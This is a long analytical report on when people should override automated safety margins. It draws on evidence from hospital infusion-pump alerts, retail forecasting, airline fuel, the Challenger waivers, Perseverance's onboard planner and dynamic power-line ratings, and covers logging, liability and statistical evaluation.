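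The Act does not list the fields that an override record needs. Its requirement that logs name the people who checked a result applies only to remote biometric identification. For other systems, a log could record that a margin fell from 30 minutes to 15 but not who approved the change or why. An organisation that wants the approver and the reason recorded will have to add those fields itself.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep records. CAISO began restricting imports on 26 July 2023, and its monitoring department published its analysis on 21 February 2024. With a six-month limit, CAISO could have deleted the records of the first decision almost four weeks before that. A safer rule would start the retention period when the override ends and prevent deletion while a review is open.

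### Who answers for harm

Suppose the van arrives at 17:05, after the pharmacy has closed, and the ward goes without the dressings. The dispatcher knew the risk was one in twelve. If she had the authority and good reason to accept it, the late arrival doesn't make her decision wrong.

Responsibility shifts if the software showed the dispatcher a risk of one in a hundred because an engineer had used the wrong trip records. She then accepted a risk she couldn't see, and the engineer or the software company should answer for the error. If the manager sets delivery targets that dispatchers can meet only by cutting margins every afternoon, the organisation has in practice made the decision, even though each record carries a dispatcher's name.

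People often blame the operator in these cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

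In a more recent case involving a margin, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had designed the car to wait one second before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

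The driver was responsible for her inattention, but she hadn't chosen the one-second delay or decided to work alone, yet she was the only person convicted. Elish's argument gives investigators a reason to look beyond the person nearest the controls, though it doesn't excuse careless operators.

There are still good reasons to hold individuals responsible. An authoriser who has to sign a decision may examine it more carefully. An organisation can treat compensation as a business cost, but it is harder for a person to treat the possible loss of a licence that way. And if blame always falls on "the system", a dispatcher who invents a safety reason to get a van out early has little to fear.

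Too much personal blame can make people overcautious. A dispatcher who agrees to relax a margin has her name on the record if the van is late, but if she refuses and a patient waits longer, few people will connect the wait to her refusal. Electricity operators face a similar imbalance, because a blackout attracts far more attention than a slightly higher price. That may be one reason they raise forecasts so often, though CAISO's figures can't confirm it. Recording refusals and their consequences would make the two kinds of mistake easier to compare.

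Slavkovik and colleagues would require anyone who overrides a machine's refusal to accept liability. That seems too broad for an employee using someone else's planner, because she would also be liable for errors in its design. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it knew and could change. The dispatcher is responsible for checking the evidence, staying within her authority and giving an honest reason. The designer is responsible for how the software calculates and displays the margin. The organisation is responsible for staffing, training and targets, and for letting known faults continue.

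An injured person shouldn't have to wait while the organisation and its supplier settle their shares of the liability. Employers in Britain and the United States are generally liable for harm that employees negligently cause in the course of their work, so the organisation can pay first and recover money from the supplier afterwards. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, which makes claims against its maker easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. A complete override record could then be the best defence for a maker whose safety margin was sound.

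## Whether human overrides improve on the planner

Even a good record of who relaxed a margin and what they knew doesn't show whether the planner's own plan would have turned out better. The most useful field evidence on this question comes from hospitals, shops, factories and airlines, and much of it involves ordinary software with no AI. When hospital staff deliberately override a dose limit, reviewers usually agree with them. Companies' manual changes to stock decisions and sales forecasts have had more mixed results.

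### Passing dose limits in hospitals

Infusion pumps are the closest match to a relaxed safety margin, and nurses override the soft limit nearly every time the pump warns them. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode an average of 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts. They also overrode 97.8 per cent of the alerts that appear when someone changes the infusion rate by a large percentage in one step.

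The records didn't include the drug, the patient's condition or the nurse's reason, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 1.2 million soft-limit overrides were right. The researchers, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, count an alert that leads to a changed setting as a "good catch", but they acknowledge that the original setting might have done no harm.

Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, studied a neonatal unit from 2014 to 2016. Nurses overrode 79 per cent (8,075 of 10,168) of the alerts for doses above the upper soft limit. Many of these doses were 20 to 50 per cent over that limit but still well below the hard one. The hard limit stopped 160 attempts, some at many times the maximum dose. The researchers examined 20 of these and found 15 real discrepancies. In the other five,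 nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill its tubing.

In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) reviewed the notes of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital in 2016 and 2017 to find out how often overrides were justified. The alerts appeared when a clinician prescribed a dose, not when a nurse set the pump, and prescribers overrode 93.0 per cent of them. A pharmacist and a research assistant compared 1,418 overrides with criteria that specialists had agreed on, and judged 88.8 per cent appropriate. They judged 426 of the 429 overrides for continuous infusions appropriate.

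The software took its limits from a commercial drug database that the hospital hadn't adapted for intensive care. Many of the infusions that set off an alert followed the hospital's own dosing guidelines. The prescribers therefore often had relevant information that the software lacked. Only 15 of the overrides looked like typing errors, such as an extra zero.

The evidence on harm is weaker. Among patients who received the drug, Wong and colleagues report drug-related harm after 5.0 per cent of inappropriate overrides (1 of 20) and 1.3 per cent of appropriate ones (10 of 791), and they call the difference statistically significant. But if both groups had faced the same risk, at least one of the 11 harmed patients would have been among those 20 about 24 per cent of the time. When all overrides are counted, harm followed 0.6 per cent of the inappropriate ones and 0.8 per cent of the appropriate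 ones.

The number is so small partly because 139 of the 159 inappropriate orders never reached the patient. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught the mistakes. If so, checks after the override prevented much of the potential harm, and the same decisions might cause more harm in a system without them.

A related intensive-care study covered five types of prescribing alert. Reviewers judged 81.6 per cent of its 2,448 overrides appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports the study's rates of potential or definite harm as 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. For dose alerts, the rates were much closer, at 17.6 and 11.1.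 Dose alerts are the type most like a planning margin, so the overall sixfold difference shouldn't be applied to margins.

### Slips and deliberate decisions

In *Enhanced Notification of Infusion Pump Programming Errors*, Evans, Carlson and colleagues followed up alerts in a 24-bed unit in Salt Lake City from 2007 to 2009. If a nurse didn't correct a setting outside the limits within 30 seconds, their computer system flashed a warning on every screen in the unit. A pharmacist investigated all 970 warnings and judged that 137 had prevented potential harm. All 137 came from obvious programming mistakes. In one typical case, a nurse meant to give 75 micrograms of fentanyl an hour but set the pump to 75 millilitres, ten times the intended dose.

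Nurses corrected 135 of these settings straight away and the other two within minutes, so the pharmacist found no case of a nurse knowingly keeping a dangerous setting. Dopamine set off 84 warnings, none of which he linked to potential harm. One cause was a limit set at exactly the increase that the heart specialists always used. These findings are encouraging about deliberate overrides, but they rest on the pharmacist's judgment alone, and Evans and colleagues don't describe any attempt to hide the nurses' responses from him.

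Evidence is mixed on whether pumps with limits reduce harm, as they should if nurses usually override for good reasons and correct their slips. Ohashi, Dalleur and colleagues (2014), in *Benefits and Risks of Using Smart Pumps to Reduce Medication Error Rates*, reviewed 21 studies, including only one randomised trial, which found no difference in harm. According to the review, Nuckols, Bower and colleagues also found no effect on preventable harm when they compared intensive-care patients before and after two hospitals introduced such pumps. Another before-and-after study, of pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers, found a 22 per cent drop.

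One explanation is that staff can bypass the limits. In the randomised trial, they ran about a quarter of infusions outside the drug library. On a simulated ward, nurses who met a hard limit after setting a wrong dose corrected it 75 per cent of the time and otherwise switched the pump to a mode with no dose limits. The log of a pump used this way would record a successful block, followed by an unchecked infusion.

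### Stock decisions and sales forecasts

Retailers can test overrides more directly than hospitals, because a bad decision about spare parts costs money but seldom hurts anyone. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a company selling replacement car parts. Its merchants could override a data-driven tool because they might have information the tool lacked. Overall, their overrides reduced profit by nearly 6 per cent.

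Overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. This is probably because a newer product has little sales history for the software to learn from, so a merchant who talks to garages may know more. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows.

Company sales forecasts show a similar pattern. Forecasting software produces a figure, which staff then change to allow for events such as a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies. The changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which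 the researchers attribute to optimism.

A planner who halves a forecast probably has a specific reason, such as a cancelled order, but one who adds 3 per cent may only be reacting to last month's random variation. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier article on the same four companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) concluded that staff adjusted forecasts far too often.

In forecasting, the size of a person's change to a forecast is a rough sign of how much they know. A large cut to a safety margin might also reflect good information, but it leaves less protection than a small cut if the information is wrong, so the forecasting pattern does not show that large cuts are better.

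Profit and forecast error also differ from safety outcomes. Averages are sensible for a retailer, which can lose money on one part and recover it on another, but a safety margin often protects against a rare, severe loss that later successes can't make up for. If relaxing a robot's margin saves a minute on each of 9,999 trips and injures somebody on the next, the average trip time can improve despite the injury. The commercial studies are therefore better evidence about when people have useful information than about how much risk they should take.

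### Extra fuel on airline flights

People who can change a safety margin often make it larger. Airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, load contingency fuel for events such as unexpected headwinds or a queue to land. Many airlines' flight-planning systems recommend an amount based on past flights, for example enough to cover the extra fuel burned on 95 out of 100 similar trips, but the dispatcher can load more.

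That fuel has weight, so the aircraft burns some of it carrying the rest. Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* estimates that on a typical flight at one American airline, 4.48 per cent of the fuel burned went on carrying fuel that the aircraft never used. Contingency fuel above a reasonable buffer, and fuel for alternate airports that the rules didn't require, accounted for 1.04 percentage points of this. Carrying that excess cost the airline $51.7 million over a year.

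These figures measure the cost of the caution but not its benefit to the airline. The extra fuel may have saved some flights from diverting. The estimate also depends on what buffer the researchers consider reasonable, and the dispatchers may have had reason to distrust the recommendation. *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* attributes the limited use of these recommendations to weaknesses in how systems calculate them, and proposes a machine-learning method to make them more reliable.

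Working conditions may also encourage caution. Munro and Mogford, in *Managing variability*, observed dispatchers at three US airlines and found that they planned fuel alongside other tasks, with frequent interruptions and recalculations. Adding extra fuel is an easy way to allow for whatever they haven't had time to check. California's grid operators also add margin, by raising demand forecasts. A study that counted only the margins people relaxed would miss these additions and the waste they can cause.

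### Why raw comparisons mislead

The simplest way to judge overrides is to compare results with and without them, but people choose when to override. Suppose the depot's dispatchers mostly relax the arrival margin on clear days. Each column of these invented figures covers 1,000 runs.

| Weather | Vans late with the full margin | Vans late with the margin relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 of 500 (1%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
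| Fog | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All runs | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |

Relaxing the margin doubles the chance of being late in both clear weather and fog. Yet the totals make relaxing it look much safer than keeping it, because the dispatchers avoided relaxing it in fog, when delays are more common. Comparing days with the same weather corrects this, but only because the depot recorded the weather. Often the dispatcher's real reason for an override, such as a remark from a driver, isn't in the data.

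In hospitals, the bias can go the other way. Very ill patients are more likely to need unusually high doses and more likely to get worse whatever the dose, so harm after an override may come from the illness rather than the dose. A few patients can also skew the figures. In the newborn unit, one patient accounted for 75 per cent of a month's alerts, including all 415 for one opioid. Nurses who override hundreds of alerts for the same baby are in effect repeating one judgment, so counting each alert separately greatly overstates the evidence.

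Even perfect records don't show what would have happened under the rejected plan. When a van waits for a late parcel and still arrives on time, depot staff don't find out whether the hospital could have managed without the parcel until the next day.

### Estimating what the rejected plan would have done

A trial can fill that gap by deciding at random when people may override. Suppose the depot allows overrides on 10,000 randomly chosen runs and forbids them on another 10,000. A missed delivery means that a parcel arrives too late or stays behind. With permission, dispatchers relax the margin on 1,000 runs, and 6 per cent of all runs in the group have a missed delivery. Without it, the figure is 8 per cent. The average benefit of an override is

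(8% − 6%) / 10% = 0.2 missed deliveries avoided

where the 10 per cent is the share of runs on which dispatchers used their permission. The depot has to compare all the runs in each group, because the dispatchers still choose which ones to override. The division also assumes that permission changes nothing on the other 9,000 runs. It might, if dispatchers spend so long on requests that they neglect the rest.

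Companies have run experiments like this on commercial decisions. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, for instance, used two field experiments to measure the effect of managers' interventions at Zalando, an online retailer where algorithms price most products and managers can overrule them.

Rare accidents are much harder to study. Suppose a serious accident happens once in 10,000 runs, an override doubles the risk, and dispatchers override a tenth of runs. A trial comparing runs where overrides are allowed with runs where they aren't would need about 16 million runs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. Randomly granting or refusing individual override requests would cut that to about 235,000 requests in each group. But some people with a good reason would be refused, which is hard to defend when a patient's treatment depends on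 the answer. A hospital could ethically randomise only cases where specialists don't know which choice is better.

A trial's result may also stop applying if people's behaviour later changes. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, warns that staff may rely on a tool less if it starts giving more false alarms. The study suggests randomly assigning advisers to students, to help separate the effect of the adviser's judgment from that of the tool, and recommends recording the algorithm's output together with how the adviser used it.

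Replaying the rejected plan in a simulator needs no trial and puts nobody at risk. In the completed record, the van's trip took 67 minutes. If it had left at the planned time of 15:30 and taken just as long, it would have arrived at 16:37 without the late parcel. The override therefore added a parcel to that day's load without making the rest late.

The replay is less reliable when other people would have reacted to the different decision. If a robotaxi had driven on instead of stopping at a junction, the cars around it would have moved differently, and the simulator can only estimate how. The simulator may also omit the same things the planner missed. If a supervisor stopped the robotaxi because a police officer had waved at it, and the simulation leaves out the officer, the planner's decision to continue will look better than the supervisor's decision to stop.

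In blind expert review, specialists judge what the right decision was from the information available at the time, ideally without knowing the outcome or which choice came from the planner. Wong and colleagues used a partly blind method. The reviewers who assessed harm didn't know whether the override had been appropriate, but those who assessed appropriateness knew that every case was an override.

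Reviewers can also agree with one another and still be wrong, especially if they trained in the same place or use the same guidelines. In the Boston study, 10 of the 11 harmed patients had received a drug after an override that the reviewers considered appropriate. The reviewers judged whether the order met the agreed criteria, not whether it left the patient better off. The notes they read may also leave out what the prescriber noticed at the bedside.

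When a safety margin guards against serious harm, an organisation could use replay to find the overrides that made a difference and ask reviewers to judge those blind. It could limit randomised trials to cases where a mistake would do little damage.

### When an override is likely to help

A person doesn't have to be right every time to improve on the planner. If a correct override gains G, a mistaken one loses L, and q is the chance of being correct, overriding pays off on average when

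q > L / (G + L)

If a mistaken override does as much harm as a correct one does good, the person has to be right more than half the time for overrides to do more good than harm overall. If a mistake does 19 times as much harm, the person has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. If the Boston reviewers' 88.8 per cent were the chance that an override was beneficial, their overrides would do more good than harm only if the harm from a mistake were less than about eight times the benefit of a correct override. A fixed floor, or a pump's hard limit, improves the balance by limiting the harm a mistake can do.

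The strongest reason to override the planner is having relevant information that it lacks. The intensive-care prescribers knew their hospital's guidelines, and the car-parts merchants seem to have known something about newer products. It helps if the information is specific enough for somebody else to check, such as "The pharmacist will stay until 17:20", rather than a general feeling that the software is too cautious.

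An authoriser should also ask whether the planner already has the information. If its forecast includes the clear weather, a dispatcher who cuts the margin because of that weather counts it twice. This may partly explain what went wrong with the merchants' overrides on mature products.

Time pressure makes these checks harder. In the newborn unit, nurses with urgent patients sometimes set a pump to two to four times the dose so that its tubing filled in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. A nurse who forgets to reset the rate gives an overdose. Evans and colleagues found that some nurses briefly raised the dose of dopamine when a patient didn't respond soon enough. In both cases the nurses had a reason to hurry but no new evidence that the higher rate was safe.

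Habitual overriding is hard to tell from good judgment, because someone who overrides nine alerts in ten may be right each time. Between 2014 and 2016, the share of infusion starts that produced an alert in the newborn unit rose from 2.8 to 4.9 per cent, and the share of alerts that nurses overrode rose from 71.4 to 76.4 per cent. Nurses may have begun to confirm alerts without reading them, or more of the alerts may have been needless. In Boston, prescribers gave a reason for only 23 per cent of their overrides. More than half of those reasons were "will monitor", which does not specify who will monitor or what they will look for.

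Incentives can bias overrides in either direction. A sales team that wants more stock may inflate its forecast, and an airline dispatcher who fears a diversion may load more fuel than the flight needs.

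## When repeated overrides should change the margin

Suppose the depot's dispatchers cut the thirty-minute margin on forty of their last sixty runs, and every van arrived on time. Thirty minutes may be too long, in which case the manager should lower the base value so that dispatchers don't have to keep requesting overrides. But the dispatchers may have grown used to a risk that hasn't yet made a van late, and lowering the base value would then make their bad habit the default. The number of overrides is the same in both cases, so the manager needs other evidence.

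### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it, were supposed to seal each joint. NASA's procedure for flying with damaged seals worked much like a series of overrides, though no AI planner was involved in the launch decision.

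The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, reported that NASA had classed the booster seals as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that the seals had no backup. After a flight in 1985, engineers found that gas had eroded a secondary O-ring in a nozzle joint, so the primary one must have failed. In July NASA placed a launch constraint on later flights, a formal hold that somebody had to resolve or waive before each launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, both imposed the constraint and waived it. The six flights before Challenger's last all flew under his waivers and returned safely. The joint that failed on Challenger was between two booster segments, not at the nozzle, but it used the same two-ring arrangement.

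Each waiver covered one flight and had a named approver, so it met two of the conditions for a well-limited override. But hardly anyone above Mulloy could see the series of waivers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, did not know that Mulloy had imposed constraints and then waived them. The Commission found no mention of them in the "several inches of paper" from the chain of reviews.

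The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also criticised NASA's problem tracking, in which staff concentrated on damage outside the range seen on earlier flights. Once a shuttle had returned safely with a certain amount of erosion, the same amount on a later flight attracted less attention.

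### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She had expected to find misconduct. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she says she tested this by examining the three most controversial apparent rule violations. She found that the people involved had followed NASA's rules, including those for granting waivers.

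Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. The "deviance" was the behaviour of the joint, which let hot gas reach seals that the designers had never meant to erode. In the cycle she described, which repeated over several years, a sign of danger appeared, staff formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each acceptance became part of the evidence for the next. No step looked reckless to the people taking it, partly because they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted.

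Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that this explanation substitutes culture for power. In his view, people with more authority overruled people who saw the danger clearly. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather. Marshall's managers challenged them, and a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection.

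His criticism fits that evening better than the previous six months, when the waivers went through without a comparable confrontation. The two accounts also call for different remedies. An outsider who reads the whole series of waivers may notice a danger that others have stopped noticing. But if managers are overruling people who do notice it, the outsider also needs the power to stop the launch.

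Vaughan's idea has another weakness as a warning sign. Engineers on any complicated machine accept small anomalies, and most of these never lead to an accident. This pattern is easy to find after a disaster, but it is also present in many projects that end well. An organisation therefore can't conclude from the pattern alone that its overrides are dangerous.

### What a run of successes proves

Six safe flights are weak evidence that a risk is small. If an override fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent and comparable, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

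p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Uneventful overrides | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Mulloy's six uneventful waivers were therefore compatible with a failure rate of more than one in three. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of failing, six in a row would have succeeded 53 per cent of the time. The 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last still left an upper bound of about 12 per cent on the failure rate. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, found that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. To support the managers' figure with successes alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

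The bound is an upper limit, so the real rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones, so sixty successful overrides on clear afternoons don't put an upper limit on the risk in fog.

The same arithmetic can show that a margin is too large, if the accepted risk is fairly high. Suppose the depot's margin is meant to leave one van in 20 late, but 200 vans in a row arrive on time with the full margin. If the risk were 5 per cent, that would happen about once in 30,000 times, so the margin is almost certainly larger than the manager intended. If the accepted risk were 1 in 1,000, however, a margin of the right size would produce the same run 82 per cent of the time, so the run would be almost no evidence that the margin was too large. A clean record is therefore least useful for judging margins that guard against rare, severe harm.

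### Near misses and distance from the limit

Recording only whether each trip was on time or late discards most of the useful information. Suppose two depots have each cut the margin on 20 runs with no late arrivals. Vans at the first depot arrived an average of 12 minutes before closing, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, while those at the second arrived an average of 8 minutes before closing, with a standard deviation of 5. If arrival times follow a normal distribution, the risk of a late arrival is about 1 in 30,000 at the first depot and 1 in 18 at the second. Twenty trips are too few to establish the smaller figure, especially if delays have a long tail, but they are enough to show that the depots face very different risks. Counting only successes would have given both depots the same upper bound of 14 per cent.

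Near misses also help because they happen more often than failures. If one van in 1,000 arrives late and one in 20 arrives with less than five minutes to spare, 100 trips will probably include about five near misses and no failure. The manager can then spot a rise in near misses long before a van is late.

In Challenger's case, the damaged seals were the near misses. The evening before the launch, the people discussing temperature considered only the flights with damage. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so they saw no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission later plotted the flights without damage as well. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage.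 This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the Commission drew the dividing line after seeing the data. The air was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off, 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

People also have to understand what they are measuring. On one flight, an O-ring eroded by a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would seal until the damage reached a full radius, and NASA took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all. The erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could be sure that the next ring would erode by the same amount.

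These signs can help a reviewer decide which explanation is more likely.

| Evidence | Margin probably too large | Tolerance of danger probably growing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the overrides | A condition that someone else can check, such as clear weather | "It was fine last time" |
| Distance left from the limit | Measured, and consistently large | Shrinking, or no longer measured |
| Near misses | Rare, even with the smaller margin | Recurring, and accepted as normal |
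| Size of the overrides | Steady | Each one goes a little further than the last |
| Cause of any warning signs | Known | Unexplained |

### Curiosity's unused time

Mars rovers provide the best-documented case of margins that left a lot of time unused. On Curiosity, activities ran 28 per cent shorter than planned on average, according to Parjan and Gaines in *In OBP We Trust*, which takes the figure from *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* by Gaines, Doran and colleagues. The study covered three campaigns over 67 Martian days, according to a shorter account by Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*. The researchers left out campaigns in which the rover took samples or placed instruments against rocks, so the average may not hold for that work.

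Finishing 28 per cent early on average does not by itself prove that each margin was too large. Suppose an activity's duration is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To keep the risk of an overrun at 1 per cent, planners would have to allow 83 minutes, and the activity would then finish 28 per cent early on average. To judge the margin, an engineer needs to know how widely the durations varied and how often the activities overran.

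The bigger waste came from Curiosity's fixed start times. On Perseverance, activities in effect share one margin because the onboard planner can change when they start. When an activity ends early, the planner can start the next one or let the rover sleep. When one runs long, the planner can delay the next and keep the rover awake if there is enough charge.

The planner cannot lower the energy limits. Operators still set the minimum and maximum battery charge, the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over, and the peak power. Waldram (2025) says in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that drives may not take the battery below 40 per cent.

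### Testing the onboard planner

JPL did most of its software testing after Perseverance landed, so the testers had about 500 Martian days of real plans and measurements. Reich and Chien (2025) explain in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that the team dropped its formal Monte Carlo tests (many simulations with randomly varied conditions) because it had this flight data. They add that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

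The testers converted old plans into the new format and ran them in simulators. They also injected false temperatures and forced activities to fail or run long. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 57 anomalies, which the team resolved by correcting the software or giving operators a new rule. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. Reich and Chien later counted 182 test cases and 59 problem reports, plus six anomalies that appeared only in flight, though their count may include work on the second release.

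Trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023. The planner first controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, with dummy activities that moved nothing. In the next trial it also handled radio sessions, heating, shutdown and wake-up. It ran a full day of real science and engineering only in the last trial. When it took over regular operations on 5 October 2023, it could shift activities earlier or later but had to keep their order. A later release let it reorder activities and add optional ones.

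The team had also discussed what would make it go back to the old method. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria, which included repeated planning shifts of more than eight hours and weaknesses in checking commands. Almost any strange behaviour in the heating would probably have been enough.

Early on, the rover had to discard about 20 per cent of the energy it saved because of limits on the battery's charge. By late 2024 the planner had added nearly 800 metres of driving, up to 75 metres in a single drive, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). After two failed attempts to collect a sample, the planner switched the rover off and saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge, so the team could try again the next day without first spending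 a day recharging.

These figures also come from JPL, which had no second rover doing the same work with the old method. The safety record is reasonably strong for a new system. Waldram attributes 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports from October 2023 to early 2025 to the new planning system, including its ground tools, and none of them made the team stop using it. Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 the rover had completed 11,864 activities under the planner, and no anomaly had forced a return to the old method. The team had gone back to the old method only for planned interruptions, such as the weeks when the Sun blocks communication with Mars, and for software updates and recovery from faults.

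The ground team's energy model is still too cautious. Hazelrig and colleagues say that JPL uses three power models and has not reconciled them. To compensate for the caution, operators mark some activities as optional, and the ground model leaves these out of its energy count. In Chien's informal analysis, 96 per cent of the optional activities ran. This workaround is fairly safe because the rover checks its actual charge before running them. But when operators rely on a workaround so often and it nearly always succeeds, the team has good reason to correct the model.

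### Changing a limit, and leaving one alone

Perseverance's engineers have also revised base values directly. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rover's self-driving software originally rejected slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. That limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor for three years. Then, for about two months in 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made autonomous driving impossible. A team changed the limit after simulations indicated that this would not harm the rover's overall driving performance.

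The old tilt limit had been reasonable. On its way out of the crater, Perseverance met a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that looked firm but gave its wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped early. On another slope of about 20 degrees, the wheels slipped by more than 94 per cent, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there. The rover could attempt such slopes because a separate check measured slip and stopped the rover if its wheels slipped too much. Relaxing the tilt limit would have been much harder to justify without that check.

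The first change to the robotic arm's force limit was too crude. In December 2021 the arm stopped while unfolding because a sideways force exceeded the limit by one newton, roughly the weight of an apple on Earth. Engineers raised the limit, but similar stops occurred twice in 2024. They then used flight data to work out how the force varied with the rover's tilt and the arm's temperature, and set limits specifically for folding and unfolding, still within what the structure could bear. The arm may still stop needlessly in the worst conditions, but the new limits match the cause of the problem better than a single higher limit did.

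On one drive in December 2024, a temporary override was better than a permanent change. The rover tracks its movement by comparing photographs, and it normally stops if this fails repeatedly. One 75-metre stretch was so featureless that it produced 42 per cent of all such failures in the mission. Engineers switched off the usual protection for the drive and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. According to the design specifications, the rover could free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there was firm. Since the cause was local and the method worked 99.83 per cent of the time overall, the failures did not justify weakening the protection everywhere.

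### Power-line ratings that follow the weather

A power line gets hotter as it carries more current, and a hot line sags and can be damaged. Its rating is the most current it may carry without exceeding a safe temperature. Many American companies used to calculate a rating from one high summer air temperature and use that rating for months, even on cool days. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, changed this in Order No. 881, *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2021).

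If cooling depends only on the difference between the line's temperature and the air's, the permitted current is roughly proportional to

√(T_max − T_air)

where T_max is the line's highest safe temperature and T_air is the air temperature. Suppose the town's 400 MW line may reach 75°C, and its rating assumes air at 40°C. At 20°C the line could carry about 500 MW. At 45°C it could safely carry only 370 MW, so the fixed rating would be too high. Real calculations also include wind, sunshine and the heat that the line radiates.

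Order 881 requires ratings for service over the next ten days to reflect each hour's forecast air temperature and whether the sun is up. The companies had to comply by July 2025, although FERC gave some grid operators more time. The order doesn't require them to adjust for wind, which can cool a line considerably, so ratings can still include a cautious assumption about wind.

If operators had often raised the limit on cool days, a manager could have replaced the 400 MW limit with a fixed 450 MW. That would still waste capacity at 20°C and would make the line more dangerous at 45°C. When most overrides have the same measurable cause, adding that cause to the calculation is usually better than choosing a new fixed number.

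### Steps for revising a base value

Revising a margin shouldn't depend on someone noticing a pattern. The depot could review any margin that dispatchers change more than five times in a month for the same reason. It should count increases too, since a dispatcher who adds ten minutes every Friday may have found a margin that is too small. A near miss, or a change in the route or the vehicles, should also trigger a review.

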